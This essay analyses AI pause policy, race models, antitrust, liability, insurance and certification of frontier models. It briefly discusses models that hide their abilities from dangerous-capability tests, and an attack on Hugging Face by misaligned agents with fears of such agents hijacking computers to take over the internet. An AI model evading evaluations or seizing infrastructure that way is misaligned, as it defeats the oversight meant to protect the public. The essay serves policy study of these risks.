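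Under a moratorium, society pays c for certain and avoids the catastrophe. Under a conditional pause, it pays c only when the alarm goes off, whether rightly or wrongly, but suffers the loss when the test misses a catastrophic model:

expected cost of a conditional pause = c(qs + (1 − q)f) + q(1 − s)L

The moratorium is better when c is less than this, that is, when

c(1 − qs − (1 − q)f) < q(1 − s)L

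Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2%, and the test catches 80% of catastrophic models and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. The left side is then 0.886c and the right side 0.004L, so the moratorium is better if it costs less than about 0.45% of the loss. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the limit is about $4.5 billion. The conditional pause is the best of the three options if pausing costs between about 0.45% and 14% of the loss, and never pausing is best above that range.

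The answer is very sensitive to the quality of the test:

| Chance that the test catches a catastrophic model | A moratorium is better if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% of the loss |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 0.45% |
| 95% | 0.11% |
| 99% | 0.02% |

False alarms matter less. If their rate rose from 10% to 50%, the limit would rise only from 0.45% to 0.81% of the loss, because frequent false alarms bring the cost of a conditional pause closer to that of a moratorium. The chance of catastrophe matters about as much as the quality of the test. If that chance were 10% instead of 2%, the limit would be 2.4% of the loss.

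People who disagree about pausing often disagree about s, the probability that tests catch a catastrophic model. There is no good way to measure s because nobody has a collection of catastrophic models to try the tests on. Testers can plant a known flaw in a model and see whether their colleagues find it, but the result is little evidence of how well they would detect a model that hides its abilities. For such a model, s could be close to zero, and a conditional pause would then be triggered almost only by false alarms.

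The model assumes that a pause prevents the catastrophe, but it may only delay it if developers use the time badly and then build the same system. If a pause of either kind prevents a catastrophe only a quarter of the time, the moratorium's limit also falls to a quarter of its value, about 0.11% of the loss. A conditional pause may also prevent more harm than an unconditional one, because the developer has an alarming model to study and some idea of what to fix, while researchers have only older models to work with after an unconditional halt.

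The calculation also leaves out rivals. If one company stops and four equally dangerous ones carry on, most of the risk remains, and it could grow if the company that stopped was the careful one. This is Anthropic's reason for no longer promising to pause alone. A joint pause would avoid the problem but might break competition law. The problem is worse between countries, given MIRI's 2025 estimate that China was only months behind. If the pause covers all the serious competitors, L becomes the harm from the whole field, and the case for accepting c is far stronger. This is why campaigners for a moratorium usually want it to be international and enforced by a compute cap.

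The model also doesn't show how a moratorium would end. A moratorium with a fixed end date needs no test, but it ends whether or not anyone has made progress. Chips also accumulate in the meantime. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found recently, developers would have nearly seven times as much after a two-year moratorium on training. The first models trained afterward could be a larger jump than Anthropic's old margin for error allowed.

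A condition such as scientific consensus on safety avoids that problem, but scientists would probably want tests before they agreed, so a moratorium that needs no detection to start would still need it to end. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the general pause ends when the new department has clear rules, which is easier to establish. But a department that wanted the pause over could write weak rules quickly, and a Congress that refused to fund the department could prolong the pause indefinitely. The United States had a similar arrangement for virus research. In October 2014 it paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, and lifted the pause in December 2017, once there was a new process for reviewing proposals.

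### Company heads call for a slowdown

In September 2026, some of the people building frontier models asked for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

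Amodei wanted companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states. He distinguished this "pacing" from halting training. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. With current models, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

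This objection to the 2023 letter is serious but not decisive, because governments could have used the six months to write rules even if alignment researchers had learned nothing. The objection also implies that a pause is more useful the closer models are to being dangerous, which favours a conditional pause if the tests are good enough to time it well.

Sam Altman replied on the social network X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and said that OpenAI had been discussing the matter for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Musk agreed too, as he had in 2023. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to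 the public. As the leader, Anthropic would benefit most from a slowdown that preserved every company's position.

By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed its next training run and paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved. Anthropic would extend the training delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. That condition for resuming is vague, and Anthropic will judge for itself whether it has been met. The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors didn't expect a short pause to cost Anthropic much.

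Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects stopping altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wants legal limits on the speed of AI development. Under one of them, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six such steps a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The wait would apply even to a model that had passed every safety test, so it is closer to a short, recurring moratorium than to a pause triggered by test results, although somebody would still have to decide which models are significantly more powerful.

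Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal on the same day, to set limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and adjust them over time. This would require a way to measure the gap. Neither proposal binds anyone else yet. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models' abilities.

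## Antitrust and market structure as safety tools

Competing AI companies can't slow development together without agreeing on how fast to improve their products, and antitrust law is largely meant to stop such agreements. Some people who worry about AI risk therefore want governments to relax the law for safety work. Others want governments to enforce it harder, because they see the size of the leading companies as part of the danger. Neither approach depends on a test first finding a dangerous model.

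### Smaller companies or cooperating ones

People who would limit AI companies' size, mergers and cloud partnerships think concentrated control is dangerous in itself. A company with the only very capable models could abuse its position even if every model passed every test. They also think very rich companies weaken regulators by lobbying them, hiring their staff and controlling most of the information about the technology. Their proposal works only if limits on size would reduce these dangers without creating a worse one, such as a faster race. Karpf calls the present situation, in which a few unencumbered companies race for market share and investors' money, "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". This criticism applies to both concentrated power and racing, but adding competitors might reduce the concentration while making the race worse.

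People who would relax antitrust law assume that companies would slow down or share safety work if they could trust their rivals to do the same, and that the law, or their lawyers' fear of it, stops them. For relaxing the law to work, the companies would also have to be able to check on one another and resist using the permission to raise prices or shut out newcomers, and nobody outside the agreement could be close enough to overtake them. Sharing safety work depends on fewer of these assumptions than slowing down does. An article in Lawfare suggests, for example, that developers could build standard evaluations together and attack each other's models to find faults.

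### A model of the race

The best-known argument that more competitors mean more danger is a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

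A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

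s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

(If this is more than 1, they take every precaution.) Each extra team lowers s, because a team that probably won't win has less to lose by taking risks.

When teams know only their own capability, the least capable take the most risk. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader wins, but its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

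The table uses their formulas with μ set to 2, so dropping every precaution helps a team half as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

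The number of teams matters most here, followed by enmity. Extra teams usually add risk, but they make the race safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. With the relative importance of capability (μ) at 6 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. When capability and enmity are both low, a race in which teams know one another's capabilities can be safer than one in which they know only their own.

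Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to change the number of teams is to encourage them to merge, which a strict merger policy would prevent. But their model leaves out the main reason for such a policy, because it counts any AI that works as a success, even if one company then has power over everybody else. It also assumes that a disaster is the worst possible outcome for the team that causes it. A real company can lose no more than it owns, so even a monopolist with nobody to race would have some reason to skimp on safety.

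### What test results tell a rival

In this model, testing can increase risk. A team that learns its own capability moves from the table's top row to the middle one, and publishing the results moves everyone to the bottom. With two teams and an enmity of 1, private testing raises the risk from zero to 33%, and publication adds another 9 percentage points. With five teams, publication adds less than one point. So if the model is right, most of the added risk comes from developers testing their own models, which they would do for commercial reasons anyway.

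The model assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers don't, so an alarming result from a dangerous capability evaluation may also show them that they are in more danger than they thought, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra did. Whether publication helps depends on what rivals learn from it. A score on a hacking benchmark mostly shows how far ahead the developer is, while a description of its safeguards, or of how an AI model misbehaved, mostly helps others to be careful.

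Rivals probably learn little from published scores for released models, because they can buy access and run their own tests. Results for unreleased models are more sensitive, since they reveal a lead that competitors couldn't otherwise measure. A developer could give those results to a regulator or an outside evaluator in confidence and publish only whether the model met the standard. But secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge.

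### How well the model fits

Today's industry is closest to the bottom row of the table. Companies know roughly where their rivals stand, and the leading American ones are only months apart. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a growing consensus that AI development might soon need to slow down but that no company could do so alone without falling behind. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter saying much the same. The letter, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

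The model also has a single prize, while real developers release new AI systems every few months and a company that falls behind can catch up. That makes desperate gambles less attractive, though the model would fit better if AI systems that build their successors made one company's lead permanent.

It also treats safety purely as a handicap. One reader objected in *AI arms race* that a team may need some safety for its system to be effective in the real world. Amodei goes further and says safety can help a company recruit. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own impression and it flatters his company, but some effect seems likely. He admits that this approach works best for a leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up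 the whole field.

The same reader suggested adding a government regulator. If a law required every team to choose a safety level of at least 0.9, no team would lose ground to a rival by obeying it, and the chance of disaster could never exceed 10%. Cutting the number of teams from five to two helps less if teams know their own capability or everyone's, since the risk in the table is still at least 19%. But the law would work only if someone could check how careful each team was.

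### What cloud partnerships give the partners

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, a year after ordering the companies to provide information. The partnerships together involved more than $20 billion of investment. In return, the cloud companies got rights to a share of the developers' equity or revenue and, to varying degrees, consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the money on their partners' cloud services.

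The FTC's staff warned that such deals could make chips and engineers harder for other developers to get, make it expensive to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The study was about competition, but some of its findings are relevant to safety. Google builds its own frontier models, but its stake in Anthropic gives it less reason to mind if Anthropic wins. In the race model, this is lower enmity, which reduces risk. A partnership could also raise the risk if it shows one developer how far another has got.

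Merger law is hard to apply to partnerships like these. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority spent 15 months examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI before deciding in March 2025 that it couldn't review it as a merger, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI without controlling it. In October 2025, a group of consumers sued Microsoft over the partnership. *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint* (2025) argues that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is anticompetitive and harmed them, because Microsoft held back the computing power OpenAI needed and so kept ChatGPT's price up. A compute cap would also restrict the supply of computing power, and would do so deliberately.

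The most important government monopoly case against a frontier developer is probably the one against Google, although it concerns internet search. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, and in September 2025 banned exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine or its Gemini app, among other remedies. The government had at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the demand in March 2025, partly because it feared unintended effects on the AI industry. The FTC's case against Meta over Instagram and WhatsApp also took nearly five years, from December 2020 to November 2025, and the FTC lost.

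### The slowdown as an alleged conspiracy

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The case, Buist v. Anthropic, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and they are asking for an injunction and treble damages (three times their loss).

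According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The proposal was Amodei's essay of September 12 calling for a slower pace, and the acceptance was the favourable response of the other companies' leaders. As confirmation, the plaintiffs cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said a few days later that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

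Amodei had written that it would help if the US government mediated talks between developers, or at least enabled them by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. The complaint cites the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

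The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety worries are fake, and they don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for rules. They will probably struggle to prove an agreement, because companies that independently reach the same conclusion break no law, and praising a rival's essay isn't the same as promising to do what it proposes. Altman's clearest commitment, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), was to match Anthropic's offer of access for outside evaluators, which isn't a limit on speed. Still, companies have a reason to stop asking for permission if doing so becomes evidence of guilt.

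### Exemption, guidance or law

If the companies do reach an agreement, they face a real legal risk. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, or "per se", without considering justifications. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that an agreement to limit output is a standard example of a per se violation, and that a joint pause closely resembles such an agreement. Even a court that weighed benefits might refuse to count safety among them. In National Society of Professional Engineers, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous engineering.

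Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers are then notified and pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, but the scheme probably has little effect. A formal agreement would bind the companies but might be illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, since one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The features that would make the pause work, such as commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an agreement.

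Few people in power wanted to change that. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption the companies sought as broad and reports that the administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Yet Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had got a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill at one stage earlier in the year.

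In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow down for safety needed special protection. Hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common answer in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would be enough. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said the agencies should not weigh safety against competition at all, and cited the engineers' case. A third wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lack the incentives to keep the public safe.

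Guidance wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the four subscribers. But it could cover a good deal of safety work, and Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to coordinate on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. The agencies are also revising their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

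Felstead thinks a statute is the cleanest answer. If the law told every developer to stop at a given point, whether a test threshold or a compute cap, obeying it would not be a conspiracy and nobody would need a waiver. This suggests that the companies' critics and Amodei want compatible things, since he too has asked for legislation. They disagree about whether companies should be allowed to coordinate while Congress does nothing.

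### Could anyone test fifty frontier developers?

An evaluation takes weeks and a monopoly case takes about five years, so a court can't respond to a particular model. Merger review is quicker because it happens before the companies combine, but it doesn't address companies that grow large without buying others. Testing can hold back one dangerous model, but it doesn't change the competition that made the developer hurry.

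Breaking up the leading developers would also make testing harder. Suppose five companies each release four frontier models a year, and an institute has the staff to test 20 models a year properly. If 2% of models are dangerous and a test catches 80% of those, the institute would test every model and miss an average of 0.08 dangerous ones a year. If 50 smaller companies released 200 models a year instead, the institute could test only a tenth of them, chosen at random, and would miss about 3.7 dangerous models a year if the models were equally dangerous. To get back to 0.08, the smaller companies' models would have to be about 46 times less likely to be dangerous.

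Breaking up large AI companies might improve safety if the smaller companies couldn't afford the largest training runs. A testing institute would do better by picking the most worrying models than by picking at random. Small companies would also find it harder to refuse access or intimidate a regulator. But each would have fewer people working on security, and cheaper training would let them build more capable models each year. A compute cap would address that growth in capability more directly than a breakup, since it limits what every company can train, however many there are. With a cap in place, a breakup would be useful mainly for reducing concentrated power, which neither the cap nor testing would do.

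## Where structural measures need tests, and where the two conflict

Structural measures don't depend on tests finding danger, but test results usually inform the size of a compute cap, the amount of damages and the end date of a moratorium. Testing and structural measures can therefore support each other. They conflict when a law lets a developer escape a structural duty by passing a test.

### What would still work without tests

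If companies, government institutes and nonprofits all stopped running dangerous capability evaluations, officials could still count chips, collect incident reports and see what customers did with released models, but nobody would deliberately check what a model could do.

Inspectors could enforce a compute cap just as well without tests, but legislators would struggle to choose its level. The caps that Aguirre and MIRI propose differ by a factor of a thousand, and there would be little evidence for preferring one to the other. A legislature could rely on experience instead, and freeze training at the size of the largest model that the public had used for two years without a disaster. It would also have to lower the limit on a fixed schedule as algorithms improved. Exemptions would be harder to set. A regulator could exempt medical models based on their training data, such as scans and patient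 records. That would work for a model that reads X-rays, but a model trained on proteins might help to design both drugs and toxins, and a list of its datasets wouldn't show how good it was at either.

In court, the difficulty would be proving cause. Records showed whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, so no capability test was needed. But if a criminal used a model's advice to make a weapon, the developer could argue that the criminal would have succeeded without it. The natural check is an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a harmful task. Without one, the victims would have to rely on chat logs and evidence of what the criminal already knew. To prove negligence, they would also have to show that the developer should have foreseen the harm. Accidents at other companies could partly replace test results as evidence of that. The lack of tests would be a bigger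 problem for Weil's punitive damages, because jurors would have little evidence for estimating the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen.

An insurer could still write policies but would have trouble pricing them. Past claims are a good guide to the cost of car accidents, but there have been few claims for frontier AI and none for a catastrophe. The insurer could look at the developer's security, number of customers and model size. These would help it price ordinary losses, but they wouldn't distinguish a model that could cause a catastrophe from a harmless one of the same size.

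Without tests, a licensing authority could still judge companies by their security and staff, but it couldn't choose between two models from the same company. The work of competition authorities would hardly change, unless companies asked for permission to slow down together and the authority had to decide whether this made anyone safer.

A moratorium would start on a set date, and a legislature could end it on another set date or when a new agency opened. But a condition for ending it such as scientific consensus on safety would be almost impossible to meet, unless researchers learned to prove mathematically that a system was safe.

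Experience can replace tests only for harms that have already occurred, so the decisions with no good substitute for tests are mostly about catastrophes that haven't happened yet. Structural measures are mainly meant to prevent these same catastrophes. A government that adopted those measures and stopped paying for tests would still have working rules, but it would have to guess how strict to make them.

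### Shavell's case for using both

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) showed why a government might want both safety rules and liability. Economists had previously treated the two as alternatives and recommended whichever was cheaper to run.

In his model, each firm chooses how much to spend on care. Let x be that spending, p(x) the resulting chance of an accident, and h the harm an accident would do. Each firm knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across firms. The ideal spending minimises the total cost to society:

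x + p(x) × h

Under liability, a firm minimises its own cost. If q is the chance that victims sue and y is what the firm owns, that cost is:

x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

Under liability, a firm spends too little on safety if its victims might not sue or if it couldn't pay the damages in full. A regulator can avoid these problems by ordering every firm to spend the same amount. But because it can't tell which firms are more dangerous, it makes the safe ones spend too much and lets the dangerous ones spend too little.

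If both rules apply, each firm spends the larger of the two amounts. Liability pushes the more dangerous firms above the regulator's standard, so the regulator can lower the standard and spare the safe firms some needless expense.

In Shavell's example, each firm could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with every amount equally common. Each extra dollar spent on care cuts the chance of an accident by about a tenth. If the regulator acts alone, the best standard requires $86.12 of care, the ideal amount for a firm that could do $55,000 of harm. The table gives the best standard when firms are also liable. The last column, calculated from his formulas, covers firms that could do $100,000 of harm. Ideally, these firms would spend about $92 on care.

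| Each firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best standard | Firms that the standard affects | Spending by the most dangerous firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm | $89 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm | $84 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All of them | $86 |

In the bottom row, liability is so weak that adding it to the standard changes nothing. The incentive is far weaker still for the developer in Ramakrishnan's example, which has $5 billion and risks doing $200 billion of harm. The model therefore suggests using both rules for accidents that a developer could pay for, and relying on regulation for catastrophes. But the regulator in Shavell's model knows the average harm and how much each dollar of care reduces the risk. Nobody knows either figure for AI catastrophes, and tests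 are one of the few ways to learn about them.

Shavell also considers a regulator that knows about a danger common to all firms, as a government institute with classified knowledge of weapons might. Firms expect the danger to add $10,000 to the harm from an accident, but the true figure may be zero or $20,000. With the assets and lawsuits in the top row, the best standard is $70 if the firms are right, $81 if the danger is twice what they expect, and zero if it doesn't exist, because then the firms' exaggerated fear of lawsuits already makes them careful enough. On this view, a regulator that learns from tests should be as ready to relax its rules as to tighten them.

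### When nobody knows what a court will demand

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives another reason to combine liability with safety regulation. Under a negligence rule, a firm often can't predict how much care a court will demand. This problem remains even if every victim sues and every firm can pay.

Suppose a firm is already taking the ideal amount of care. Its accidents cost $10 million on average, and it has a 50% chance of being found negligent if one happens. Another $1 million of care would prevent $1 million of harm, but the firm expects to save only $500,000 from this because it would have had to pay for only half of that harm. The extra care would also make a finding of negligence less likely. If the chance falls by two percentage points, the firm saves another $200,000, for a total of $700,000. This is less than the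 extra care costs, so the firm cuts back and takes too little care. If the chance falls by ten points, the firm saves $1.5 million in total and takes more care than it should.

Taking more care reduces a firm's chance of being held liable only a little when courts might demand almost anything, but a lot when the firm knows roughly what standard they will apply. Firms therefore take too little care when the standard is very uncertain and too much when it is slightly uncertain. Kolstad and colleagues mention genetic engineering as a technology whose legal standard was very uncertain in the 1980s. Frontier AI is probably in the same position now, with few cases decided and little agreement on what a careful developer would do.

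They found that adding a minimum safety rule always increases care, so it helps when uncertainty has made firms careless and hurts when they are already overcautious. Where it helps, the best minimum is usually below the ideal level of care, because the threat of a lawsuit also makes firms take care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a comment on the final 1990 article, added an assumption that completed the argument. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* also finds that combining the two can be best when compensation is only partial, as it must be when the victim dies.

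These results support combining liability with a modest legal duty to test. Requiring developers to run standard tests would set a minimum, and fear of a lawsuit would give them a reason to run better ones.

### Insurers and compute thresholds that call for tests

If the law requires insurance, an insurer can demand tests even if no statute mentions them. Suppose developers need $10 billion of cover for each model. Half of all models have a 1% chance of causing a loss of that size in a year, and the other half have a 0.1% chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge about $55 million a year per model to break even. If a test catches 80% of the more dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others, the break-even price falls to about $26 million for a model that passes and rises to about $90 million for one that fails.

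A developer confident in its model would gladly pay $5 million for that test. A developer that suspected its model was dangerous would rather not take the test, but the insurer could guess why it had refused and charge it close to $100 million. Most developers would therefore take the test even if the law didn't require it. The insurer would also have a reason to find a good test, because it pays the claims when a test misses something. But it would have no such reason to worry about losses above the limit of the cover, because it doesn't pay for those.

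Compute thresholds combine the two kinds of rule more simply, by using a count of operations to choose which models to test. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Amodei proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. Authorities could block or reverse the release of a model that didn't meet high standards.

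Choosing the wrong compute level is less serious for a testing threshold than for a cap. A cap set too low deprives society of useful models, whereas a threshold set too low only leads to some unnecessary tests. A legislature can therefore set a threshold well below any cap it would accept. A regulator could also test a random sample of models below the threshold to estimate how often it misses dangerous ones.

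The same month, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would make government testing compulsory but wouldn't let the testers stop a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing institute, would run the tests. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a developer could also go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on the institute having enough staff. The blueprint backs up testing with liability for severe harms and offers no blanket safe harbour. If a developer released a model after an alarming result, anyone the model later harmed could use that result as evidence. This is a sensible way to give a test some force without a veto. But the blueprint states the liability rule only as a general principle, and as Khan notes, whether the other duties have any consequences depends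 on how Congress writes that rule into law.

### Immunity for certified models

Shavell observes that obeying a safety regulation doesn't normally protect a firm from lawsuits, and his case for combining regulation with liability depends on this. Suppose that in the top row of his table, any firm that spent the required $70 became immune. No firm would spend more, not even those that the threat of a lawsuit had pushed to $89. Accidents at the most dangerous firms would become more than six times as likely. The regulator could raise the standard to $86.12 to make up for the immunity, but liability would then contribute nothing. In the bottom row, immunity would do no damage because liability was already contributing nothing.

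California considered this kind of immunity in 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have required the state's attorney general to approve private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary. A defendant sued over an injury or property damage could have defeated the claim by showing that the system was certified at the time, unless the misconduct was intentional. As drafted, the defence would probably have applied to strict liability claims as well as negligence claims.

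To win approval, a certifier would have had to submit a plan for auditing developers and dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. The attorney general could have accepted or rejected the plan but not changed it. Each certifier would also have audited its own independence from the industry. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

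In *SB 813*, an April 2025 analysis, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected strongly to the bill's immunity provision. In their example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family couldn't have sued the company or the software's developer. The certifier might have lost its approval but would have faced no other penalty.

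The analysis argued that developers would do the minimum needed for a certificate and then have little economic reason to look for new dangers. Companies using a certified system would have a reason not to investigate it, because knowing of a danger might make a later injury look intentional. Certifiers would also compete for customers, most easily by lowering their standards. An insurer that lowered its standards would have to pay for the resulting accidents, but under the bill the victims would have borne that loss.

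McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless the evidence showed otherwise. The presumption covered only developers, so the company with the self-driving cars would have lost its protection. It also protected developers much less than the immunity did, because the victim in a negligence case usually has to prove carelessness anyway, and the presumption would be irrelevant under strict liability.

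By January 2026, the legislature's summary of the bill no longer listed any protection from liability. In September, Governor Newsom signed a version that sets up a voluntary system for assessing AI models, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The certifiers are now called independent verification organizations, and the idea has spread to other legislatures. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, for instance, would license such organizations to verify how developers reduce risk.

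A law could also offer immunity to any developer that publishes its safety framework and test results. This would be worse than certification, because nobody would have to judge the quality of what was published. A developer could report alarming results, release the model anyway and keep its immunity. Although the public would learn more about the danger, immunity would give the developer less reason to reduce it.

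### Whether certainty is worth the price

Supporters of SB 813 argued that the technology changes too fast for an ordinary agency, and that expert bodies could update their standards more quickly. In their letter to the committee, signed by academics and civil society experts, they said that developers need legal clarity and an incentive to meet the latest standards. A developer that can't predict what a court will demand may avoid auditors because their reports could help a plaintiff. If certification gives it some certainty, it will let auditors in, and they may find dangers that a lawsuit would have revealed only after somebody was hurt.

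Immunity attracts developers only to the extent that they fear liability, so it appeals most to the developers whose incentive to be careful it would weaken most. A developer that expects to pay $100 million in damages over a model's life would accept a $20 million certification process to avoid them. But those expected damages are also its main financial reason to be careful, and a weak test would be a poor replacement. A developer that expects to pay only $1 million would lose little of its incentive under immunity, but it wouldn't spend $20 million on a certificate.

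It could still be a good bargain for a developer that fears unpredictable courts more than the average cost of liability, perhaps because a single verdict could ruin it. But a legislature can make courts more predictable without offering immunity. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the bill, pointed out that courts can already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of reasonable care, and can disregard a bad one. In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, a clearer legal standard also makes careless firms take more care. Clarity is therefore a better reason to publish standards than to grant immunity.

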